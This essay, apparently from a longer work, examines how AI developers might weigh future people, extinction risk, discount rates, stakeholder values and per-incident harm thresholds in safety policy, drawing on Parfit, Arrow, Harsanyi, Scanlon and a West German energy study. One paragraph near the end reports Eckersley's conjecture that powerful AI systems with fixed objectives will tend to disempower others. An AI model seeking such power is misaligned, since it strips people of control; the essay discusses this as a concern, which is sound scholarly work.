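Having no shares should make trustees more faithful, but it doesn't protect them from pressure. In 2023, OpenAI's directors, who had no duty to increase profits, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes how he was back within five days, after a campaign by Microsoft, other investors and staff who held valuable shares. Two of the three directors who had dismissed him then resigned. The board had the legal power it needed but few allies. Trustees who delay a launch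 for the sake of people born in 2090 can't appeal to those people for support the way a politician under attack can appeal to voters.

Shareholders might also remove the Trust's powers. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, because the arrangement was an experiment and might need fixing. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that Anthropic hadn't shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The 2026 filing addresses some of the essay's complaints about secrecy, but it is still unclear whether the Trust would win a serious conflict.

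Even a faithful representative can be mistaken. The best evidence comes from medicine, where relatives often decide for patients who can't speak. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and someone close to them tried to guess their answers. The guesses were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen the person who guessed, or when the two had discussed the matter beforehand. Five trustees are unlikely to do better at guessing what strangers in another century would want.

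Developers could test the representatives of people who cannot be asked by having them predict the views of people who can. Before a survey, the representatives could predict how people in Bangladesh, Brazil and Nigeria would weigh an earlier cancer drug against a slightly higher risk of an epidemic. If their predictions were far off, they should be less confident about what people in 2090 will want. Someone who speaks for ten-year-olds could write down what those children will want at 20, and the company could ask them ten years later. These tests would not catch every mistake, but nobody seems to be doing any such checks at present.

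A more ambitious idea is to follow what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Baum doubts that this always improves matters. Careful thought can lead someone to views that would make them a poor representative of future people. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, thought carefully about whether it is right to have children and concluded that it is wrong, because being born can harm people but can't benefit them.

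The safest way to represent people whose wishes are unknown is to protect what nearly all of them would need. The people of 2090 will almost certainly want to be healthy and to be able to undo our mistakes, but we don't know which music or religion they will prefer, or whether they will want AI in their schools.

### Extinction and the discount rate

Parfit asked his readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because killing everyone would also prevent the whole future of humanity. He expected most people to think the opposite.

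In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked members of the public to make similar comparisons. Only about a quarter agreed with Parfit, but about three-quarters did when told that humanity would otherwise have a very long and extremely good future. A representative of future people would presumably keep that future in mind, so appointing one could change which disasters a safety policy focuses on.

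Suppose a developer can remove only one of two risks. One is a one-in-500 chance of an epidemic that kills ten million people, which amounts to 20,000 expected deaths. The other is a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, which amounts to about 8,200 expected deaths among people alive today. If only living people count, the developer should remove the risk of the epidemic.

Now suppose that humanity would otherwise last another 100,000 years, with about 130 million births a year, as now. Extinction would then prevent 13 trillion lives. If each of these counts as much as a death, the one-in-a-million chance is equivalent to about 13 million deaths, and the epidemic looks minor. But whether someone who is never born has lost anything is a separate and much disputed question in population ethics, so 13 million is the largest figure one could defend rather than the obvious one to use.

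A *discount rate* reduces the weight of an event by a fixed percentage for each year until it happens. Economists who study climate change often use a formula that goes back to Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician of the 1920s:

*discount rate = pure time preference + (how fast extra money loses value as people get richer × growth in income)*

The second part concerns money, since another $100 will mean less to people in 2126 than to us if they are ten times as rich. Their wealth is no reason to care less about their deaths, so for a safety policy the argument is mostly about the first part, which gives a harm less weight just because it comes later. In their studies of climate change, Nicholas Stern set this part at 0.1% a year and William Nordhaus set it at 1.5%.

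| How the developer counts future people | Extinction risk, in equivalent deaths | Larger risk |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8,200 | Epidemic (20,000) |
| Discounted at 1.5% a year | 17,000 | Epidemic |
| Discounted at 0.1% a year | 138,000 | Extinction |
| Without discounting | 13 million | Extinction |

Nordhaus wanted a discount rate that fits how people actually save and invest. An advantage of this approach is that economists don't impose their own ethics on everyone else. But people's behaviour doesn't point to a single rate. Baum cites a review of 41 studies in which the measured rates ranged from -6%, which makes future gains more valuable than present ones, to infinity, which makes them worthless. Much of the variation seemed to come from how the researchers had measured the rates. Many of the studies also concerned people's own money, and impatience about their own spending doesn't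 entitle people to neglect strangers.

Ramsey thought it indefensible to give people less weight because they live later. A discount rate of 1.5% a year looks harmless over ten years, but over 1,000 years it makes one death today count for more than 2.9 million deaths then. Without a discount rate, however, the future can outweigh everything else. A developer could justify neglecting hospitals, or racing recklessly to build an AI system before a less careful rival does, by claiming that this makes extinction slightly less likely.

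Stern chose his 0.1% for a different reason, to account for the chance that humanity won't survive to feel the effects, which comes to about 10% over a century. This is a more defensible reason to discount, since people who never exist can't benefit from a safer world. However, it doesn't fit an AI developer very well. A climate economist can take the risk of extinction as given, but a developer that worries about extinction is trying to reduce that risk, and a fixed rate would leave out the benefit of success.

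It seems most defensible to give a death the same weight whenever it occurs, but to discount heavily for doubt about whether today's decision will still make a difference. A developer has some idea whether a safeguard will prevent deaths next year and almost none whether it will prevent them in 3026. Extinction is different because its effect doesn't fade, and the same is true of a dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow or AI systems that people can no longer switch off.

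Future people therefore give a developer a reason to add preventing irreversible losses to its objectives, alongside preventing deaths. Anthropic writes in its constitution for Claude that humanity probably won't handle the arrival of powerful AI perfectly, and that it wants people to remain able to correct their mistakes. OpenAI already treats harm that can't be remedied as a reason to track a risk. But its definition of severe harm covers both an accident that kills 5,000 people and the end of humanity, and a guardian for future people would want to separate them.

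## How can the values of very many people be combined?

A guardian for future people might add human extinction to a safety policy's list of harms, and a hospital's computer staff might add power cuts. A developer can easily agree to both, because adding an item takes nothing away from anyone else. Deciding how much each item counts is harder, since giving more weight to power cuts leaves less for everything else. A study of energy policy in West Germany separated these two tasks and finished the list, but did not finish the weighting.

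### Nine groups and one list

By 1982, West Germans had argued about nuclear power for years, and the groups involved showed little interest in compromise. The federal research ministry asked a team at the nuclear research centre in Jülich to find out what kind of energy policy people might accept. As an early step, described in *Structuring West Germany's energy objectives* (1987), Keeney, Renn and von Winterfeldt interviewed leading members of nine organisations and drew a "value tree" for each organisation. A value tree is a list of objectives with general ones at the top and more specific ones branching off below.

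Keeney, Renn and colleagues approached ten organisations, as they explain in *Die Wertbaumanalyse*. Eight gave interviews: the federations of industry and of trade unions, the Catholic and Lutheran churches, a nature conservation league, an engineers' association, an electricity company and a manufacturer of power plants. A network of ecological research institutes declined because it had already published its criteria in a book, so the team built a value tree from the book and interviewed a scientist with similar views. The federation of citizens' environmental groups met the team but never said whether it would take part.

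The trees emphasized different values. The industry federation cared about the market economy and about suppliers who might blackmail the country. The Catholic bishop Klaus Hemmerle separated "relative" risks, which people can weigh against benefits, from "absolute" risks, which threaten humanity's existence. His tree also had a branch for the monastic ideals of poverty, obedience and celibacy.

To join the trees, the team collected all the objectives, removed duplicates and sorted the rest into 85 criteria under eight headings: costs, security of supply, the economy, the natural environment, health and safety, and social, political and international effects. The groups largely agreed on the headings and differed mostly over what belonged under them. The researchers suspected that the headings matched partly because everybody names the values that society approves of.

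The groups could accept the joint list because none of them had to agree that everything on it mattered. *Decision Analytic Tools for Resolving Uncertainty in the Energy Debate* (Renn, 1986) reports that the team told them they could give any item a weight of zero. An industry lobbyist could approve a list that included the beauty of the landscape and then give it no weight. So agreement on a list is easy to get, but it's weak evidence that people share one another's values.

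Even this task took some judgement. Someone who wants clean rivers only because dirty ones make people ill doesn't need a separate heading for nature, but a conservationist would object to listing rivers under "health". In such cases, the team sometimes listed damage to nature and damage to health separately, although this broke its own rule against mixing means and ends. It left out humility and poverty because they were too specific to the churches. A trade union representative complained that objectives such as security of supply ought to follow from basic social goals. The team accepted that most of the list might be only means to health and a good life, but thought tracing every effect that far would be unmanageable.

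An AI developer could draw up a joint list in the same way with patients' groups, trade unions, security researchers and people who publish open models. The Germans' interviews took only about eight months. But one of the politicians who received their list complained that "too much is too much", and a longer list would make that problem worse.

### Who sets the weights?

Renn saw "no legitimate rationale to combine different assignments of weights into one societal weight". The team instead organised 24 groups of about 25 randomly chosen citizens, who got paid leave from work to spend four days studying four energy scenarios. The citizens rated the scenarios and weighted the main criteria. Most favoured a moderate scenario with a lot of energy conservation, and wanted nuclear power only for demand that nothing else could meet. In *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions*, Keeney,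 von Winterfeldt and Eppel describe two further forums that tested whether lay people could answer detailed questions about such trade-offs.

The Jülich team gave the citizens' weights to politicians as information, not as a decision. One of Renn's reasons was that nobody can hold the public responsible if its choice turns out badly. Another was that people can manipulate an average. Suppose three people would honestly give safety weights of 20, 20 and 50 out of 100, which average 30. If the third person says 95 instead, the average rises to 45. The median, or middle answer, would stay at 20 whatever she said, but it would ignore how strongly she felt.

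Renn thought politicians should try out different weights and see which ones changed the result. This is good advice for a developer too, because if the same release plan is best under both the patients' and the security researchers' weights, nobody has to decide whose weights are right. A later German study, *Using Value-Focused Thinking and Multicriteria Decision Making to Evaluate Energy Transition Alternatives*, followed a similar order. The researchers worked with stakeholders on a common set of objectives, then used the stakeholders' preferences to compare four options for 2030.

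### Three policies, three winners

If different weights favour different plans, the developer needs a rule for combining the weights. Suppose a new model would affect 100 people: 60 who would use it, 30 who would not, and 10 patients in a hospital whose computers are easy to attack. The developer can release the model now (P), give it to vetted users first (Q), or hold it back for a year (R). The invented scores show how well off each member of a group would be under each plan, from 0 to 10.

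| Policy | 60 users | 30 non-users | 10 patients | Average by head | Average by group | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: release now | 8 | 4 | 1 | **6.1** | 4.33 | 1 |
| Q: vetted users first | 6 | 6 | 2 | 5.6 | **4.67** | 2 |
| R: hold back for a year | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | **4** |

P has the higher average across individuals, because the 60 users together gain more than the patients lose. Averaging by group favours Q, because it gives each patient six times as much weight as each user. This may appeal to people who worry about the power of majorities, but the result depends on how the developer divides people into groups. If it counted 30 business users and 30 private users as separate groups, P would again score higher, by 5.25 to 5. Three of the nine German organisations were an industry federation, an electricity company and a manufacturer of power plants, so a group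 average would have given industry at least a third of the weight.

Protecting the worst-off means choosing R. This rule is very demanding, because it would still mean choosing R if R left all 100 people at 2.1, just above the patients' score under Q.

Leaving out the patients also changes the results. The worst-off rule now picks Q, averaging by group gives a tie between P and Q, and only averaging by head gives the same answer as before. Deciding who has standing can therefore matter as much as choosing the rule.

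### What Arrow and Harsanyi proved

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can't meet three conditions unless it makes one person a dictator, whose preferences always prevail. The first condition is that the rule must turn any set of individual rankings into one consistent ranking for the group. The second is that if everybody prefers P to Q, the group must too. The third is that how the group ranks P and Q must depend only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of R.

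Majority voting, for example, can fail to produce a consistent ranking. On a hypothetical committee of three, Ann ranks the policies P, Q, R; Ben ranks them Q, R, P; and Cat ranks them R, P, Q. Two members prefer P to Q, two prefer Q to R, and two prefer R to P, so each policy loses to another by majority vote.

One reply is to use more information than rankings provide. A ranking shows that the patients prefer R to P, but not that they would fall from 4 to 1, or how this loss compares with the users' gain. The economist Amartya Sen showed that acceptable rules exist once people's welfare can be compared, and all three rules in the example rely on such comparisons. The computer scientist Peter Eckersley similarly suggests, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, that Arrow's assumptions, including the one that nobody can compare different people's preferences, may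 not apply to AI systems.

The main harms that a safety policy addresses are deaths and serious injuries, which are among the easiest things to compare between people, since everyone has a life to lose. Comparing one person's enthusiasm for a chatbot with another's fear of it is hard, because two people who both rate their feelings 8 out of 10 may mean different things.

John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 concerns choices between gambles. It assumes that each person has consistent preferences, which maximise the expected value of some measure of how good the outcomes are for them, and that the group's preferences are consistent in the same way. It also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone in it is. The group's measure must then be a weighted sum of the individual ones. With equal weights and comparable scores,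 this is the same as averaging by head, so it would favour P.

Harsanyi's argument is a problem for the worst-off rule. Suppose two people can either have 4 each for certain or toss a coin to decide who gets 10 and who gets 0. Both prefer the coin toss, because it is worth 5 to each of them on average. But one of them will end up with 0, so applying the worst-off rule to the result means choosing 4 each, against both people's preferences.

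The economist Peter Diamond objected that a group might reasonably care about how it reaches a result. Suppose two patients each need the only dose of a medicine. A weighted sum with equal weights rates tossing a coin and giving the dose to the first patient equally, although the coin toss seems fairer. A more basic difficulty for AI is that Harsanyi's theorem assumes agreement about probabilities, while experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ enormously.

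### When the number of people changes

Eckersley thinks results about populations of different sizes are more troubling than Arrow's, because comparing people's welfare doesn't avoid them. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved several of these results, building on a paradox of Parfit's. The simplest can be shown with four imaginary worlds, where a life with welfare 1 is barely worth living and a life with welfare 100 is wonderful.

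| World | Who lives there | Compared with the previous world |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | |
| B | The same million at 101, and 99 million more at 1 | No worse, because the first million gain and the added lives are worth living |
| C | 100 million people at 3 | At least as good, because it is equal and has more welfare in total |
| D | 100 million people at 4 | Better, because everyone gains |

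If each step is right, D must be better than A. But most people would say that a world of wonderful lives is at least as good as any world in which every life is barely worth living. All four judgements are plausible, but no consistent ranking can include them all.

Some philosophers give up one of the judgements. Michael Huemer accepts that a large enough population with lives barely worth living can be better than a small, very happy one. Eckersley thinks it is irresponsible to build such a choice into a system that makes important decisions while people disagree so much about which judgement to give up. He wants the system's objectives to be uncertain instead. He also applies this argument to rigid, rule-based bureaucracies, which would include a company that made release decisions by formula.

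According to Eckersley, objectives can be uncertain in two ways. A system can leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. It must then leave at least two comparisons in the circle open, because if only one were open, the others would settle it. Or the system can assign probabilities, such as a 70% chance that C is at least as good as B. Any consistent ranking breaks at least one of the four judgements, so their chances of being broken must add up to at least 100%, and at least one of those chances must be 25% or more. In general, for a circle of *n* + 1 judgements, the highest chance is at least 1/(*n* + 1).

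A system with uncertain objectives still has to act. Eckersley suggests that it could take the action most likely to be best if that action leads by a large enough margin, and otherwise ask people to decide. He admits that none of the options is ideal. An AI developer that waits is also making a choice, and patients who need a new drug may die as a result.

Most of a developer's decisions don't depend on whether lives that never begin count as losses, because a poisoning or a blackout hardly changes how many people will ever live. Extinction would change that greatly. A safety committee that is split over the question could say in its policy that it leaves open how much worse extinction is than smaller disasters, rather than choose a number that half its members reject.

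Eckersley also conjectures that powerful AI systems with fixed, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, while systems that are uncertain about their objectives mostly won't. He offers no proof but notes that totalitarian movements have often been built on moral certainty. A company certain that it knows what is best for humanity may likewise be reluctant to let anyone overrule it.

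### Comparing one person's claim with another's

Contractualists reject the idea that the right policy is the one with the highest total. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it, and that each objection must be based on how the principle would affect individuals. In his example, a technician is receiving painful electric shocks from equipment at a television station, and rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him no matter how many millions are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as his.

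On a simple version of this view, the best of the three policies is the one whose largest complaint is smallest. A person's complaint against a policy is the number of points they lose compared with the policy that suits them best. A patient would lose 3 points under P and a user would lose 4 under R, but nobody would lose more than 2 under Q, so Q is best. The number of people in each group makes no difference, so Q would still be best if there were 60 million users.

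This view explains why it seems wrong to let ten patients suffer so that 60 people can have a slightly better product. But taken strictly, it also forbids a developer from letting one person die to save a million from losing their legs. The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve defends a compromise that adds up claims only if they are serious enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. Saving a million people from losing their legs might then outweigh saving one life, but sparing a million people an interrupted football match could not.

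Risk causes another problem for contractualists. Suppose a model is slightly useful to all eight billion people in the world but gives each a one-in-10-million chance of dying, about the same as driving eight miles in the United States. Before the release, everyone's complaint is tiny, and most people would probably accept the risk for a good enough product. After it, about 800 people are dead, and each had a very serious complaint. Contractualists disagree about whether to assess complaints before or after the release. This disagreement is central for a developer, since a safety policy mostly deals with small risks to large numbers of people.

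### Hard choices

In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), the philosopher Ruth Chang argued that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't exactly equal. She calls such options "on a par" and thinks there is no undiscovered fact about which is better.

Her argument can be adapted to a developer. Suppose one release plan would save 200 lives through medical research, while another would save fewer but leave more hospital decisions to people. The staff can't say that either is better. If the plans were equal, one more life saved by the first would make it the better choice. Yet the staff would probably be just as undecided at 201 lives as at 200, so the plans can't have been equal.

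Alternatively, the staff may not know the right answer, or the word "better" may be vague. More research could help if the staff don't know the answer, but it won't settle the matter if the options are on a par, as Chang thinks. People then have to commit to one of them. Someone who could be happy as a lawyer or a clarinettist may decide to be a clarinettist, and her commitment gives her a reason to carry on.

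This account is more appealing for choosing a career than for a developer's commitments, which mostly affect other people. If a developer chooses more lives saved over more human control, the result will affect patients and doctors. Hard choices are therefore the best ones to leave to the people affected, because the company's staff have no expertise that would give them a better answer.

A company could also call a choice hard because it disliked the answer. It could guard against this by imagining that one option was much better and asking its staff again. If 5,000 extra lives still made no difference to their answer, they would probably be avoiding the comparison rather than facing a hard choice.

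### 2,000 birds or 200,000?

All of these rules depend on reliable information about how much people value things, but people's answers are least reliable when the numbers are large. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked shoppers how much their households would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. Some read that 2,000 birds were at risk, others 20,000 or 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively.

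Most households couldn't spare $8,000, so we shouldn't expect people to pay 100 times as much for 100 times as many birds. But an extra 198,000 birds apparently added only $8 to what they would pay. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggests that people picture a single bird soaked in oil and pay according to how sad it makes them. Another explanation is that they are paying for the satisfaction of helping.

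The study was part of a bitter argument over how much oil companies should pay for spills. Exxon had funded much of the early criticism of such surveys after the *Exxon Valdez* spill in 1989. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, the economist Richard Carson accepted that such results occur but disputed that they are typical. In an earlier version, *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, he pointed to more than 30 tests that had asked separate groups about different amounts. Critics also noted that the questionnaire had described even 200,000 birds as only about 2% of the population, so all three numbers may have seemed small.

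In 1993, a US government panel co-chaired by Arrow said that a survey was unreliable if people's answers didn't respond adequately to the size of the damage, which left plenty of room for argument about what counted as adequate. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), in *On the adequacy of scope test results*, criticised an article in which Desvousges and two co-authors had invoked the panel's standard. The same three authors have also tested whether the amounts people will pay for each part of a project add up to what they will pay for the whole. Whitehead (2024) acknowledged that the three had found a mistake in his criticism of that work, but said that correcting it didn't change his conclusions. The OECD describes this survey method as still controversial after thousands of studies.

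The dispute about birds matters little for a safety policy, because even if most surveys find that people will pay more to prevent more damage, a developer needs to know how *much* more a large loss matters. There is also evidence of a similar weakness in people's judgements about human lives. David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) found that people thought it more worthwhile to save 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 than the same number in a camp of 250,000.

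### How much worse are a million deaths than a thousand?

Suppose a developer asks the public how much worse a million deaths would be than a thousand, and the typical answer is "30 times worse". If the developer used that figure as a weight, it would prefer a 3% chance of a million deaths, which is 30,000 expected deaths, to the certainty of a thousand, because 3% of 30 is 0.9 and the certain thousand deaths have a weight of 1.

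People who gave that answer probably wouldn't want this. They may have made up the answer on the spot, and a developer can check by asking in smaller steps. If someone says that 10,000 deaths are five times as bad as 1,000, and gives the same ratio for each further tenfold increase up to a million, their answers imply that a million deaths are 125 times as bad as a thousand. Their direct answer was 30, so at least one of their answers is wrong. The interviewer could then show them the choice between a 3% chance of a million deaths and a certain thousand, and let them reconsider.

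I would not be reasonable to let the public's difficulty in imagining a million deaths reduce the value of each life.

The millionth victim loses just as much as the first, so a developer should give deaths weight in proportion to their number. It should ask the public about questions that arithmetic can't settle, such as how many deaths people would risk to keep control over AI systems.

A developer can still have good reasons to treat a million deaths as more than a thousand times as bad as a thousand deaths. Hospitals would fail, governments might fall, and survivors of the original disaster would die in the disorder. But the developer can estimate these further harms separately.

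### Many small harms and one large one

The German researchers faced the same issue with accidents at power plants. Several groups wanted to separate accidents from the harm done by normal operation, and Keeney and colleagues replied that the distinction makes no difference to the person who dies. But they thought society might consider one large accident worse than many small ones. Their joint list therefore counted the deaths from a disaster under individual lives and had a separate item for damage to society, such as failing organisations and lost trust, which avoids counting the deaths twice.

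Avoiding large disasters can conflict with sharing risks fairly, as Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980). Suppose one of two workers faces certain death, and a manager can instead give each an independent 50% chance of dying. Sharing the risk seems fairer, and the expected number of deaths is still one. But there is now a 25% chance that both will die, which the original arrangement ruled out.

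Legal thresholds for single incidents, such as California's SB 53 threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, are much simpler. A model could do the same total harm in a year in three different ways, if each person who dies loses 40 years of healthy life.

| What happens | Healthy years lost | Deaths in the largest incident | More than 50 in one incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice costs a million people one day of health each | About 2,700 | 0 | No |
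| 68 people die in 68 separate accidents | About 2,700 | 1 | No |
| 68 people die in one attack | About 2,700 | 68 | Yes |

Someone who adds up harms would consider all three equally bad. A contractualist would care much less about the lost days, but would treat the 68 accidents and the attack alike, since each victim has the same complaint. The threshold separates the accidents from the attack, but neither moral view does. Damage to society can't explain much of the difference either, because 68 deaths in one place rarely bring down institutions.

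The case for a per-incident threshold is mostly practical. Investigators can usually find the cause of an attack that killed 68 people, but they may never trace 68 deaths in different cities to the same chatbot. Ordinary product liability also covers some scattered accidents. Still, a developer that used only this threshold could cause 1,000 deaths a year, one at a time, without crossing it.

A developer could add a second threshold for the total harm across all incidents in a year. It would have to estimate that total roughly, from samples of conversations, complaints and hospital records. It could then compare this estimate with the harm it expects from rare disasters, and might find that it was spending most of its safety budget on the smaller harm.
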